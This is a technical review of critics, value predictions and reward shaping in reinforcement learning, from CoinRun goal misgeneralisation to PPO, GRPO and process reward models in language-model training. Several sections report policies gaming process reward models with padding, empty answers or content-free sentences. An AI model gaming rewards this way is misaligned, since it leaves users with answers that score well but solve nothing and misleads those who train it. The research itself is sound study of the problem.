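In an actor-critic system, the failure could come from the critic, the actor or both, so a later version of the same work tested the two separately. Koch and colleagues first compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher return at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A critic that had learned what earns the reward would have predicted a higher return next to a coin than at an end wall without one.

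The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the prediction. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, although they note that these maps alone don't rule out some role for the coin.

In the second test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value just in front of the wall, where the coin was during training. An actor that sought the states the critic valued most would have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, still heading right. Although the reward in training was for the coin, the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

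The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared all but the final layers of their network. Training never included a state beyond the wall, so it never tested either of them there. If the agent had still been learning, the fall in predicted value behind the wall would have produced a negative TD error and discouraged the actor from stepping through. But once training ended, the actor chose actions without the critic, so the fall did not affect its behaviour.

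Even a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor. A critic might predict the exact return in every possible level, including those with moved coins, but the actor trains only on levels with the coin on the right. In those levels, a critic that tracks the wall can make the same predictions as the exact critic, and so give every action the same advantage. The actor would then receive the same training signal from either critic, and the exact critic's predictions for other levels would never affect it. If the actor and critic share a network, a critic that detects coins might help by supplying a coin feature, but training would not force the actor to use it.

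An agent that chose its actions by comparing exact values would go to the coin wherever it was, but one that used this CoinRun critic's values would probably stop at the wall.

### Objects that aren't there

A critic's prediction for a single image can also be wrong without affecting the agent's behaviour. Researchers examined another CoinRun agent, trained for around 2 billion steps, whose critic estimated the discounted probability of completing the level. They looked for steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted, then traced the prediction back to features in the image.

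At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. These errors, which the researchers called hallucinations, were too brief to change what the agent did.

To check that the features they had found were real, the researchers edited the network's weights to stop it from detecting buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes barely changed. The original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them.

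The variety of the training levels also affected what the critic relied on. An agent trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of them but only 62–64% of new ones. Its predicted value rose smoothly through each level, which suggests it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the prediction were irrelevant background objects. After training on 100,000 levels, agents completed about 99% of new ones, and most of the features the researchers examined matched recognisable objects.

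These tools had seemed to show that the critic valued coins. When the team behind the moved-coin experiment applied them to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the predicted value, and no single feature detected coins in every setting. One of the tools' developers pointed out problems with this analysis:

- The network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so they were more unfamiliar than the team had realised.
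- The team used the test levels both to select the most important features and to measure their effect on value. A coin feature might still have raised the value but been too weak for the method to select.
- If the coin did matter less, the cause could be that the early layers no longer detected it or that the later layers no longer gave it weight.
- The tools illustrate each feature with the images that activate it most, so coins can dominate the illustrations of a feature that gives them only a small weight.

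The objections are about how to explain the critic's predictions. The developer agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. The tests with 950 images and with the passable wall avoid most of these problems because they compare the critic's and actor's outputs directly, without first identifying features inside the network.

### What separate actors and critics represent

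Many designers give the actor and critic separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this changes. They estimated how much information the features inside each network carry about four things, and compared this with a network that the actor and critic share. The results are for PPO on Procgen games:

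| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

An example from the paper shows why the actor and the critic need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more reward for a correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective. The critic needs the number of parts left, since that determines how much reward is still to come. The ideal features for the critic don't show whether the current part is defective, so an actor with only those features would do best to reject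 every part.

The number of parts left depends on the level, so training a network to predict value accurately encourages it to recognise individual training levels, which doesn't help it in new ones. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already reported a sign of this in agents with shared networks. Agents trained on more levels did better on new levels but predicted value less accurately at the end of training.

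Separating the networks doesn't make the actor independent of the critic. The separate actor's features carried 37% more information about the return, although the critic no longer shaped them directly. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data, because the critic's predictions determine the advantages, which change the policy and therefore what the agent observes. The observations now contained more information about value, and the actor's features captured about the same fraction of it as before. This bias in data collection generally lowered performance.

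A critic can also become less useful as the actor leaves familiar situations. *WCM* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose performance on unfamiliar tasks improved at first, then fell as training continued. Replacing the critic's prediction with a constant zero improved results on unfamiliar tasks when skill on familiar ones was similar, so the critic may have been overfitting. In language-model training, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared an ordinary value network with a critic that generates text before giving its estimate. The generative critic was modestly more accurate on familiar maths problems, and on a much harder set its squared error was less than half that of the ordinary network.

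### Which feature wins

In the maze with the yellow star, the agent seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through an arbitrary one of the image's colour channels. For example, an agent that looks for a yellow gem in the green channel will find a yellow star there but not a red gem. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference.

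*Bad Habits* (2023) points out that an agent's own habits can also create misleading features. Suppose a signal at the start indicates which of two exits will give a reward, and the agent always takes the upper path to one and the lower path to the other. Its position on the way then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and rely on position. If a patch of ice pushes it from the upper path to the lower one, it will go to the wrong exit. The correlation between signal and position comes only from the policy the agent has learned, not from the game's design.

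Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue. They trained 298 agents with PPO to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained some of them on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects that they had never had to compare in training.

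Their model gives each feature a weight and adds up an object's weights to get its value. In its simplest form, training on an object closes the gap between its value and a fixed target by changing the weights of its features equally. Suppose the target is 4, at which an agent reaches a lone object 98% of the time, and all weights start at 0:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
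| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red diamond already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, so only 2 is left to share between "red" and "diamond". The agent ends up with a stronger preference for red and a weaker one for diamonds than if it had trained on the red diamond alone. It also keeps its old preference for crosses, so it would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond about 73% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded diamonds.

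Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents. In their full model, some features can also gain weight faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the weight of another. They fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order mattered less than which objects the agent had trained on.

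Shape usually outweighed colour in these agents, the opposite of the yellow-star result, so a preference in one maze is a poor guide to preferences in another. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change a preference, the model is better evidence of tendencies across many agents than of what a particular agent will do.

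### Training on the levels with the most regret

Random coins in 2% of levels helped in CoinRun, but a designer who doesn't know which features the agent is confusing may not know what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for informative levels automatically. It relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return that the agent's policy earns there:

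G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′

Suppose the true goal is to reach some cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner. A proxy is an unintended goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner don't distinguish the two goals, but most other levels do. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is perfect for the proxy loses more than C of the true return.

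The first theorem covers ordinary training, which tries to maximise the average return but in practice only gets within some margin ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard in training, yet in deployment pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC of the true return. With α = 1%, for example, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the average return in training, but could lose nearly all of the return once the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

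In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise this worst-case regret. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. An ideal policy that sees which level it is in could have zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible worst case is zero. A policy within ε of this has regret of at most ε on any levels the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment levels. An agent that ignores the cheese can't get its worst-case regret close to zero, because the adversary would place the cheese away from the corner.

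The designer doesn't need to know the proxy or which levels reveal it, but the guarantee has other conditions:

- The set of levels that the adversary can choose from must include those that the agent will meet in deployment.
- The reward must be correct in the unusual levels too.
- The agent must be able to see the whole level. With partial information, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.
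- The adversary must find the levels with the highest regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid games: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents avoided the wrong goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest version worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. Its adversary stored high-regret levels and made edited copies of them, and the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level.

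Choosing better levels helped more than training for longer. In the dish game, ordinary training did worse at very low shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. The regret-based runs took roughly twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also tested candidate levels.

Choosing the levels where the agent earns least doesn't work. In the corner game, an adversary that did this filled around 80% of its store with levels where walls cut the agent off from the cheese. No policy could earn anything there, so the agent learned nothing from them. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible return, which is zero on these levels, so selecting for regret doesn't favour them.

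The regret-based methods still failed in some conditions. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary couldn't find any unless its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Even agents that mostly went to the cheese failed to reach it in certain positions.

The adversary also needs the best possible return in each level, which is rarely available outside small games. A practical version used the highest return the agent had earned in that level. In keys and chests, an agent that wastes time on keys is unlikely to earn a high return by chance when chests are rare, so its estimated regret stays low in the levels that would correct it. With this estimate, training with the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a second policy or a value network, but a value network would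 have to be accurate in the kind of unfamiliar levels where the CoinRun critic failed.

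## What do reward predictions do in language-model training?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is 0 until the answer ends. Then a checking program or a reward model scores the whole answer, for example with 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually set γ to 1, so that the reward for a correct answer counts as much after 10,000 tokens as after 100. With γ at 1 and final rewards of 1 or 0, V(s) is the probability that the current policy will turn the partial answer s into a correct one.

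A single score gives little information about which tokens deserve credit, and some agents now write tens of thousands of tokens before they receive one. Reward predictions can help divide the credit among tokens. How training uses the predictions determines whether their errors do harm.

### How one answer gets its credit

Suppose a model solves a problem on half of its attempts. In one attempt, it takes two good steps, makes a mistake in the third and writes down a wrong result in the fourth, so the reward is 0. Its chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 after the four steps.

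PPO, the actor-critic algorithm from the CoinRun experiments, gives each token its own advantage. It usually computes this by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the critic's TD error. At λ = 0, each action's advantage estimate is just its own TD error. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving Âₜ = reward − V(sₜ). PPO also limits each update, typically by ignoring any further gain once a token's probability has changed by 20%.

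Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) have no critic. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards:

GRPO: (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

RLOO: reward − mean of the other answers

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The table below shows the failed answer's credit when four of the group's eight answers are correct. Each step counts as one action, and the critic is assumed to be perfect.

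| Method | Step 1 (good) | Step 2 (good) | Step 3 (mistake) | Step 4 (wrong result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, λ = 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Critic, λ = 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.75 | −0.10 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| GRPO | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| RLOO | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 |

With λ = 0, the good steps gain probability and the mistake receives most of the penalty. With λ = 1, even the good steps lose probability, because this answer failed. Over many answers, though, step 2 averages +0.2, the same as at λ = 0, because four in five answers that continue from it succeed, and it gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for each success and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for each failure. The group methods also favour good steps on average, but they need more answers before this effect outweighs the noise.

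In group methods, a prompt provides no learning signal when every answer in the group gets the same reward, since each advantage is then 0. The usual form of GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) identifies this as a reason GRPO training produces longer wrong answers, and people can mistake the added length for a sign that the model is learning to reason.

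Critics became less popular after DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well without one. A critic is often as large as the policy, and *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that GRPO needs about 60% as much computation per training step as PPO, which uses a critic. Developers usually discard the critic after training, so a deployed model can use reward predictions only if the policy network contains them or a separate program supplies them during search.

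### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged

A baseline is a number that training subtracts from the return before it adjusts the policy. It can be a poor prediction of the return and still leave the average update correct, as long as it depends only on the state. Let b(s) be the baseline. Its contribution to the policy gradient in state s, averaged over the actions the policy might take, is

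Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π. The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It has one adjustable number, and raising it changes the first token's log-probability at a rate of 0.3 and the second's at a rate of −0.7. The average rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0, and multiplying it by any baseline still gives 0. A baseline of 1,000 therefore doesn't change the average update, but it makes each single update about −300 or +700. Training would need a huge number of samples to average out this noise, which an accurate baseline reduces.

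Schulman and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action. A critic can even take the reference solution as input, as in some recent experiments, because the solution is fixed before the model generates its next token. But the baseline must not depend on the action. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule slightly because it includes the answer's own reward. For Dr. GRPO, this only shrinks the update. With eight answers, its advantage is always 7/8 of RLOO's.

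The proof covers only the plain policy gradient. PPO limits updates differently for positive and negative advantages, so a poor baseline can still affect which updates it limits.

### How bootstrapping lets the critic's errors in

Suppose the critic's prediction for each state is the true value plus an error e(s). With γ = 1, the resulting error in the GAE advantage is

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ)[e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

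The first term depends only on the current state, so it is a baseline error and averages out. The terms in brackets depend on the states that the action leads to, so they can favour one action over another. These terms vanish at λ = 1, but at any lower λ the policy learns partly from the critic's errors.

Suppose a critic overvalues the word "Clearly". A partial answer has a true value of 0.5 whether or not the next word is "Clearly", but the critic predicts 0.8 if it is. At λ = 0, "Clearly" gets an advantage of +0.3 and the plain alternative gets 0, so the model learns to write "Clearly". At λ = 1, both get an average advantage of 0. At λ = 0.95, the bias in the advantage of "Clearly" is only 0.015 if the overestimate disappears after one token, but 0.19 if it lasts for 20. When the overestimate disappears, the drop in predicted value produces a negative TD error, but if the drop happens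 whatever the model writes next, that error doesn't teach the model to avoid "Clearly".

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that value models resist reward hacking and tolerate imperfect predictions, because value estimates serve as a baseline and don't change what training optimises on average. This is true when λ = 1, as in the paper's experiments, but at the lower values PPO has traditionally used, errors in the value estimates can bias training. Schulman and colleagues had already warned that such a bias can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

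Unlike a frozen reward model, a critic that keeps training also corrects its overestimates, as the corridor agent did. But even at λ = 1, an accurate critic does not protect against a faulty reward, such as one from a checking program that accepts some wrong answers.

### Why critics fail on long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give an example of how a critic's errors can affect training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths using PPO with λ = 0.95. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The answers shortened because the advantages were too high for early tokens. The checking program was unlikely to reward short answers, since it scored only the final result.

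They traced this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it gives lower scores to less complete text. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning improves. Each rise is a positive TD error, which GAE credits to the tokens before it. Training on the critic's errors lowered the policy's reward, so this isn't reward hacking.

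Another problem arises in training the critic, because GAE multiplies the final reward by λ for every token between the reward and the token that receives credit. At λ = 0.95, that leaves 0.6% of the reward 100 tokens from the end, and less than 10⁻²² of it 1,000 tokens from the end. The critic's training targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of its own predictions, which may be wrong.

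Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before the policy starts learning, the critic trains on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions are reasonable. After that, the critic learns from actual final rewards (λ = 1), while the actor keeps a lower λ. These are the results on AIME, a demanding US school competition, when answers could be up to about 8,000 tokens long:

| Method | Actor's λ | Accuracy |
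|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

Once the critic was good enough, a little bootstrapping helped. Removing it lowered performance by more than 12 percentage points, because the actor's updates were then free of bias from the critic but too noisy. None of these comparisons paired the original faulty critic with an actor λ of 1, a test that would have shown directly how much of the collapse came from bootstrapping.

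*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up, keeps both changes and makes λ depend on the answer's length H: λ = 1 − 1/(αH). With α = 0.5, the final reward has a weight of about 14% in the first token's advantage, however long the answer is.

Other work confirms that training is easily disrupted at the start. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains a model to operate a phone, a critic with random initial weights made the policy collapse immediately. Training the critic in advance prevented this, as did the simpler step of starting its predictions near 0.1. When an episode was cut off early, assuming no further reward worked better than using the critic's prediction.

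A critic's predictions can also vary too little within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true chance of success at many points in an answer by having the model finish it several times from each point. The chance often changed sharply while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat, and sometimes the predictions moved in the wrong direction. In the four-step example, a critic that predicts 0.5 throughout gives every step −0.5 at λ = 1, exactly as Dr. GRPO does, so the extra computation brings no benefit. At λ = 0 it does worse, because it gives the mistake 0 and the last step −0.5.

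### Critics that reason before they predict

Making critics larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained critics of the usual kind, which read the text and output a number in one pass, to predict the success of one fixed policy. The critics had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and each size was trained with ten random seeds. The average error was similar across sizes, and at every size the error varied sharply with the seed.

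The paper suggests that computing some value functions takes more consecutive steps than a network can carry out in one pass. For example, to predict whether a half-finished proof will succeed, a critic may have to work out part of the proof. The theory shows that such value functions exist, but not that ordinary maths problems have them.

The alternative is a generative critic, the text-writing kind from the previous section, which briefly analyses the partial answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because the value depends on which model has to finish the answer. Being good at maths isn't enough to predict what a weaker model will do: GPT-5, a far stronger model at the time, made poor predictions from the same prompt, with a mean squared error of 0.129 compared with 0.051 for the trained critic.

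Unlike one-shot critics, generative critics improved with size and varied little between seeds. They were more accurate on unfamiliar maths problems and also on science questions, where the generative critic's error was 0.030 and the one-shot critic's was 0.058. The generative critic picked the best of eight possible next passages 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-shot critic and 12.5% for guessing.

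The gains in the policy were much smaller. The paper trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with each method and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks:

| Method | Main run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generative critic | 51.90% | not repeated |
| VC-PPO | 50.39% | 50.85% |
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% |
| RLOO | 49.93% | not repeated |

The best VC-PPO run reached 51.23%, 0.67 points below the generative critic, and this difference rests on a single run. Each training step with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as with PPO. All the runs used an actor λ of 1, a setting at which Yuan and colleagues found VC-PPO much weaker, so the comparison may understate what a one-shot critic can do. The evidence that critics can predict better is stronger than the evidence that better predictions produce a much better policy.

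### When a critic is worth its cost

The choice between a critic and a group average depends largely on how many answers go into each update. More answers reduce noise but leave bias as it was. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this as the similarity between an update's direction and the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match:

similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

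B is the number of answers, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that the method would reach with unlimited data. Suppose a bootstrapping critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group method has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, the critic reaches a similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the group method. The two are equal at 1,500 answers, and with 10,000 the group method reaches 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the critic.

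Wei and colleagues tested this in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On maths problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO matched or beat it with 1,024 or more. For agents that type commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the two methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, but at 2,048 attempts GRPO took 18–29% less time than PPO. The agent results come from one training run per setting.

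The critic was more useful in longer tasks. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a heavily bootstrapped PPO when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. In this task and a second simulated control task, PPO at λ = 1 did almost exactly as well as PPO with light bootstrapping. Yuan and colleagues had found a large difference on maths, so the best λ seems to depend on the task.

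### Paying predictions out as reward

Some developers use predictions as rewards, to give the model feedback before it finishes its answer. They usually use a process reward model, which scores each step. Some of these models judge whether a step is correct, while others estimate the probability that the answer will succeed, as a critic does. But when training uses the score as a reward rather than a baseline, the policy gets more reward by raising the score.

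Adding up the scores also rewards padding. Suppose a process reward model scores a problem 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 after three steps. If the language model restates the last step five times before stopping, the score stays at 0.9, and each repeat adds another 0.9 to the total. Training could instead reward the change in score from one step to the next, counting the score as 0 once the answer has ended. The repeats would then add nothing. Under either method, a correct final result earns an extra 1.

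| Answer | Total if training pays each score | Total if training pays each change |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, correct | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Three steps and five restatements, correct | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Three steps and five restatements, wrong | 6.8 | −0.5 |

When training uses each score as a reward, a padded wrong answer gets twice as much reward as a short correct one. When it uses each change in score instead, the restatements in the padded answer get 0. The changes add up to −0.5 for every answer, which is the starting score with its sign reversed, so only the final result makes total reward differ between answers.

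This is the potential-based shaping from the first section, with the process reward model's score as Φ. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such shaping doesn't change which policy is best. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other bonus based on the agent's moves can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A bonus for every step is an example, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can favour long episodes or delayed endings.

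GAE is also a form of shaping. If Φ is the critic's V, the shaped reward for a step is its TD error, and GAE adds up these shaped rewards with an extra discount of λ. When λ is below 1, later terms get less weight, so the critic's values for later states no longer cancel fully and their errors affect the advantage estimate.

The guarantee for shaping is therefore easy to lose in language-model training:

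- The score must count as 0 at the end. If training keeps the last score instead, the total includes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a model can raise it by ending on text that the process reward model overrates.
- The score must not change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a prediction of remaining length as Φ, points out that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the prediction is updated along with the policy.
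- Each token must get credit for all the later changes, not only its own. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example with two tokens whose credits are +1 and −1. The total is 0, yet the update still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards a model according to how much a tool changes correctness. Because it applies this reward to whole answers with GRPO's normalisation, the paper presents the shaping theorem as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee.

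### How policies exploited the scores, and what helped

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps in maths solutions, then used its scores to train Qwen models. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at its 25th step. The model being trained had learned to write general thoughts about how to approach a problem without ever solving it. Such thoughts scored higher than incorrect attempts at a solution, and summing increased the difference. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

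They then set the return to the lowest score among the remaining steps. In the padding example, the return from the start is 0.6 with or without the restatements. This version trained stably for over 200 steps and reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% reached with checked final answers alone. But at step 270 the process reward kept rising while correctness fell sharply. The model had begun to give empty answers or write things like "Thank you." The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these harmless openings could not take into account that nothing followed.

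The version that worked best combined the lowest score with checked final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. It stayed stable and reached 53.3%. The checked answers didn't prevent collapse by themselves, since training with them and summed scores also collapsed at step 25. They also failed in a later run with another model and doubled process rewards. The policy began producing long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps of when these answers first appeared.

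Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that two public process reward models could be exploited even without summing their step scores. They trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with GRPO. One process reward model estimates the probability of success, and they used its last score as the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The other looks for the first error, and they used its lowest score as the reward. This reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0. By then, the policy answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no errors.

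Training raised the first policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. The average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The remaining 57% wasn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly changed. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so it had few correct answers to learn from.

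In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two uses of a prediction. They took a critic from an ordinary PPO run, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the only reward. When shown one correct and one incorrect answer, the critic could tell them apart 96% of the time. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower scores, so the policy stopped reasoning altogether.

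The same frozen critic also supplied the baseline, with λ = 1. Its bias toward short answers was just as strong in that role, but a baseline can't change the average update, so the policy could exploit the bias only when the critic's predictions were used as reward.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting the average effect of length from the score and then using a threshold to convert the result to 1 or 0. With subtraction alone, accuracy rose above that of PPO with checked answers, then fell back. With the threshold, raising the score of an answer that already gets a 1 doesn't increase its reward. The converted score agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of a sample of answers, and over about 300 steps it trained the policy as well as checked answers did. The critic had first learned from about 560,000 checked answers, so the method still depends on them.

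## Do language models contain reward predictions?

A deployed language model usually has no critic, so it can act on a reward prediction only if its own network computes one while choosing tokens. Researchers look for such predictions in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In a mid-sized model, this list has several thousand entries, called coordinates.

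### Why choosing tokens might involve a prediction

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an ideal agent that prefers better actions but keeps some randomness in its choices. Its policy satisfies

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

where τ (tau) sets the amount of randomness, and Q and V include a bonus for it. Such a policy must contain information about how much better each token is than the alternatives, but it needn't contain the chance of success. Suppose two possible tokens have values of 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy problem, and 0.2 and 0.1 in a hard one. With τ = 0.1, the agent picks the better token 73% of the time in both problems, so its choices don't reveal which problem is easy. Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation, not proof.

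A more direct reason is that some tokens make sense only when an attempt is likely to succeed, or only when it is likely to fail. To predict when a writer will admit not knowing the answer, or go back to check a step, a network needs some information about how the attempt is going. Training on human text could therefore produce a rough estimate of success before any reinforcement learning.

### Decodable, used and pursued

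A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a language model's hidden state, such as whether the answer will be correct. They do this without changing the language model. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the hidden state contains information about success, but the language model may not use it. The model could also use the information without choosing its outputs to make success more likely. An automatic gearbox uses a car's speed to choose a gear, whereas cruise control uses it to keep the car at a set speed.

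A model's chance of success is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden state. The model uses this information if changing it changes what the model does. The model pursues predicted success if it chooses actions because they raise the prediction. A prediction can be available to a model that doesn't pursue it. The CoinRun agent's actor shared most of a network with the critic, yet it didn't stop where predicted value was highest.

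Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe gives two solved problems scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones 0.6 and 0.2. The solved problem has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUC can still greatly overestimate the chance of success on every problem.

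A probe can also do well by relying on the length or topic of the question. Long questions are often harder, and some topics are harder than others, so a program that sees only the text can predict success to some extent. Researchers learn something about the model from its hidden state only if the probe predicts better than such a program.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the hidden state at the end of each question, before the answer began. They averaged these states over the questions the model went on to answer correctly, then subtracted the average over the questions it got wrong. The difference is a direction, and a new question's score is its hidden state's position along that direction.

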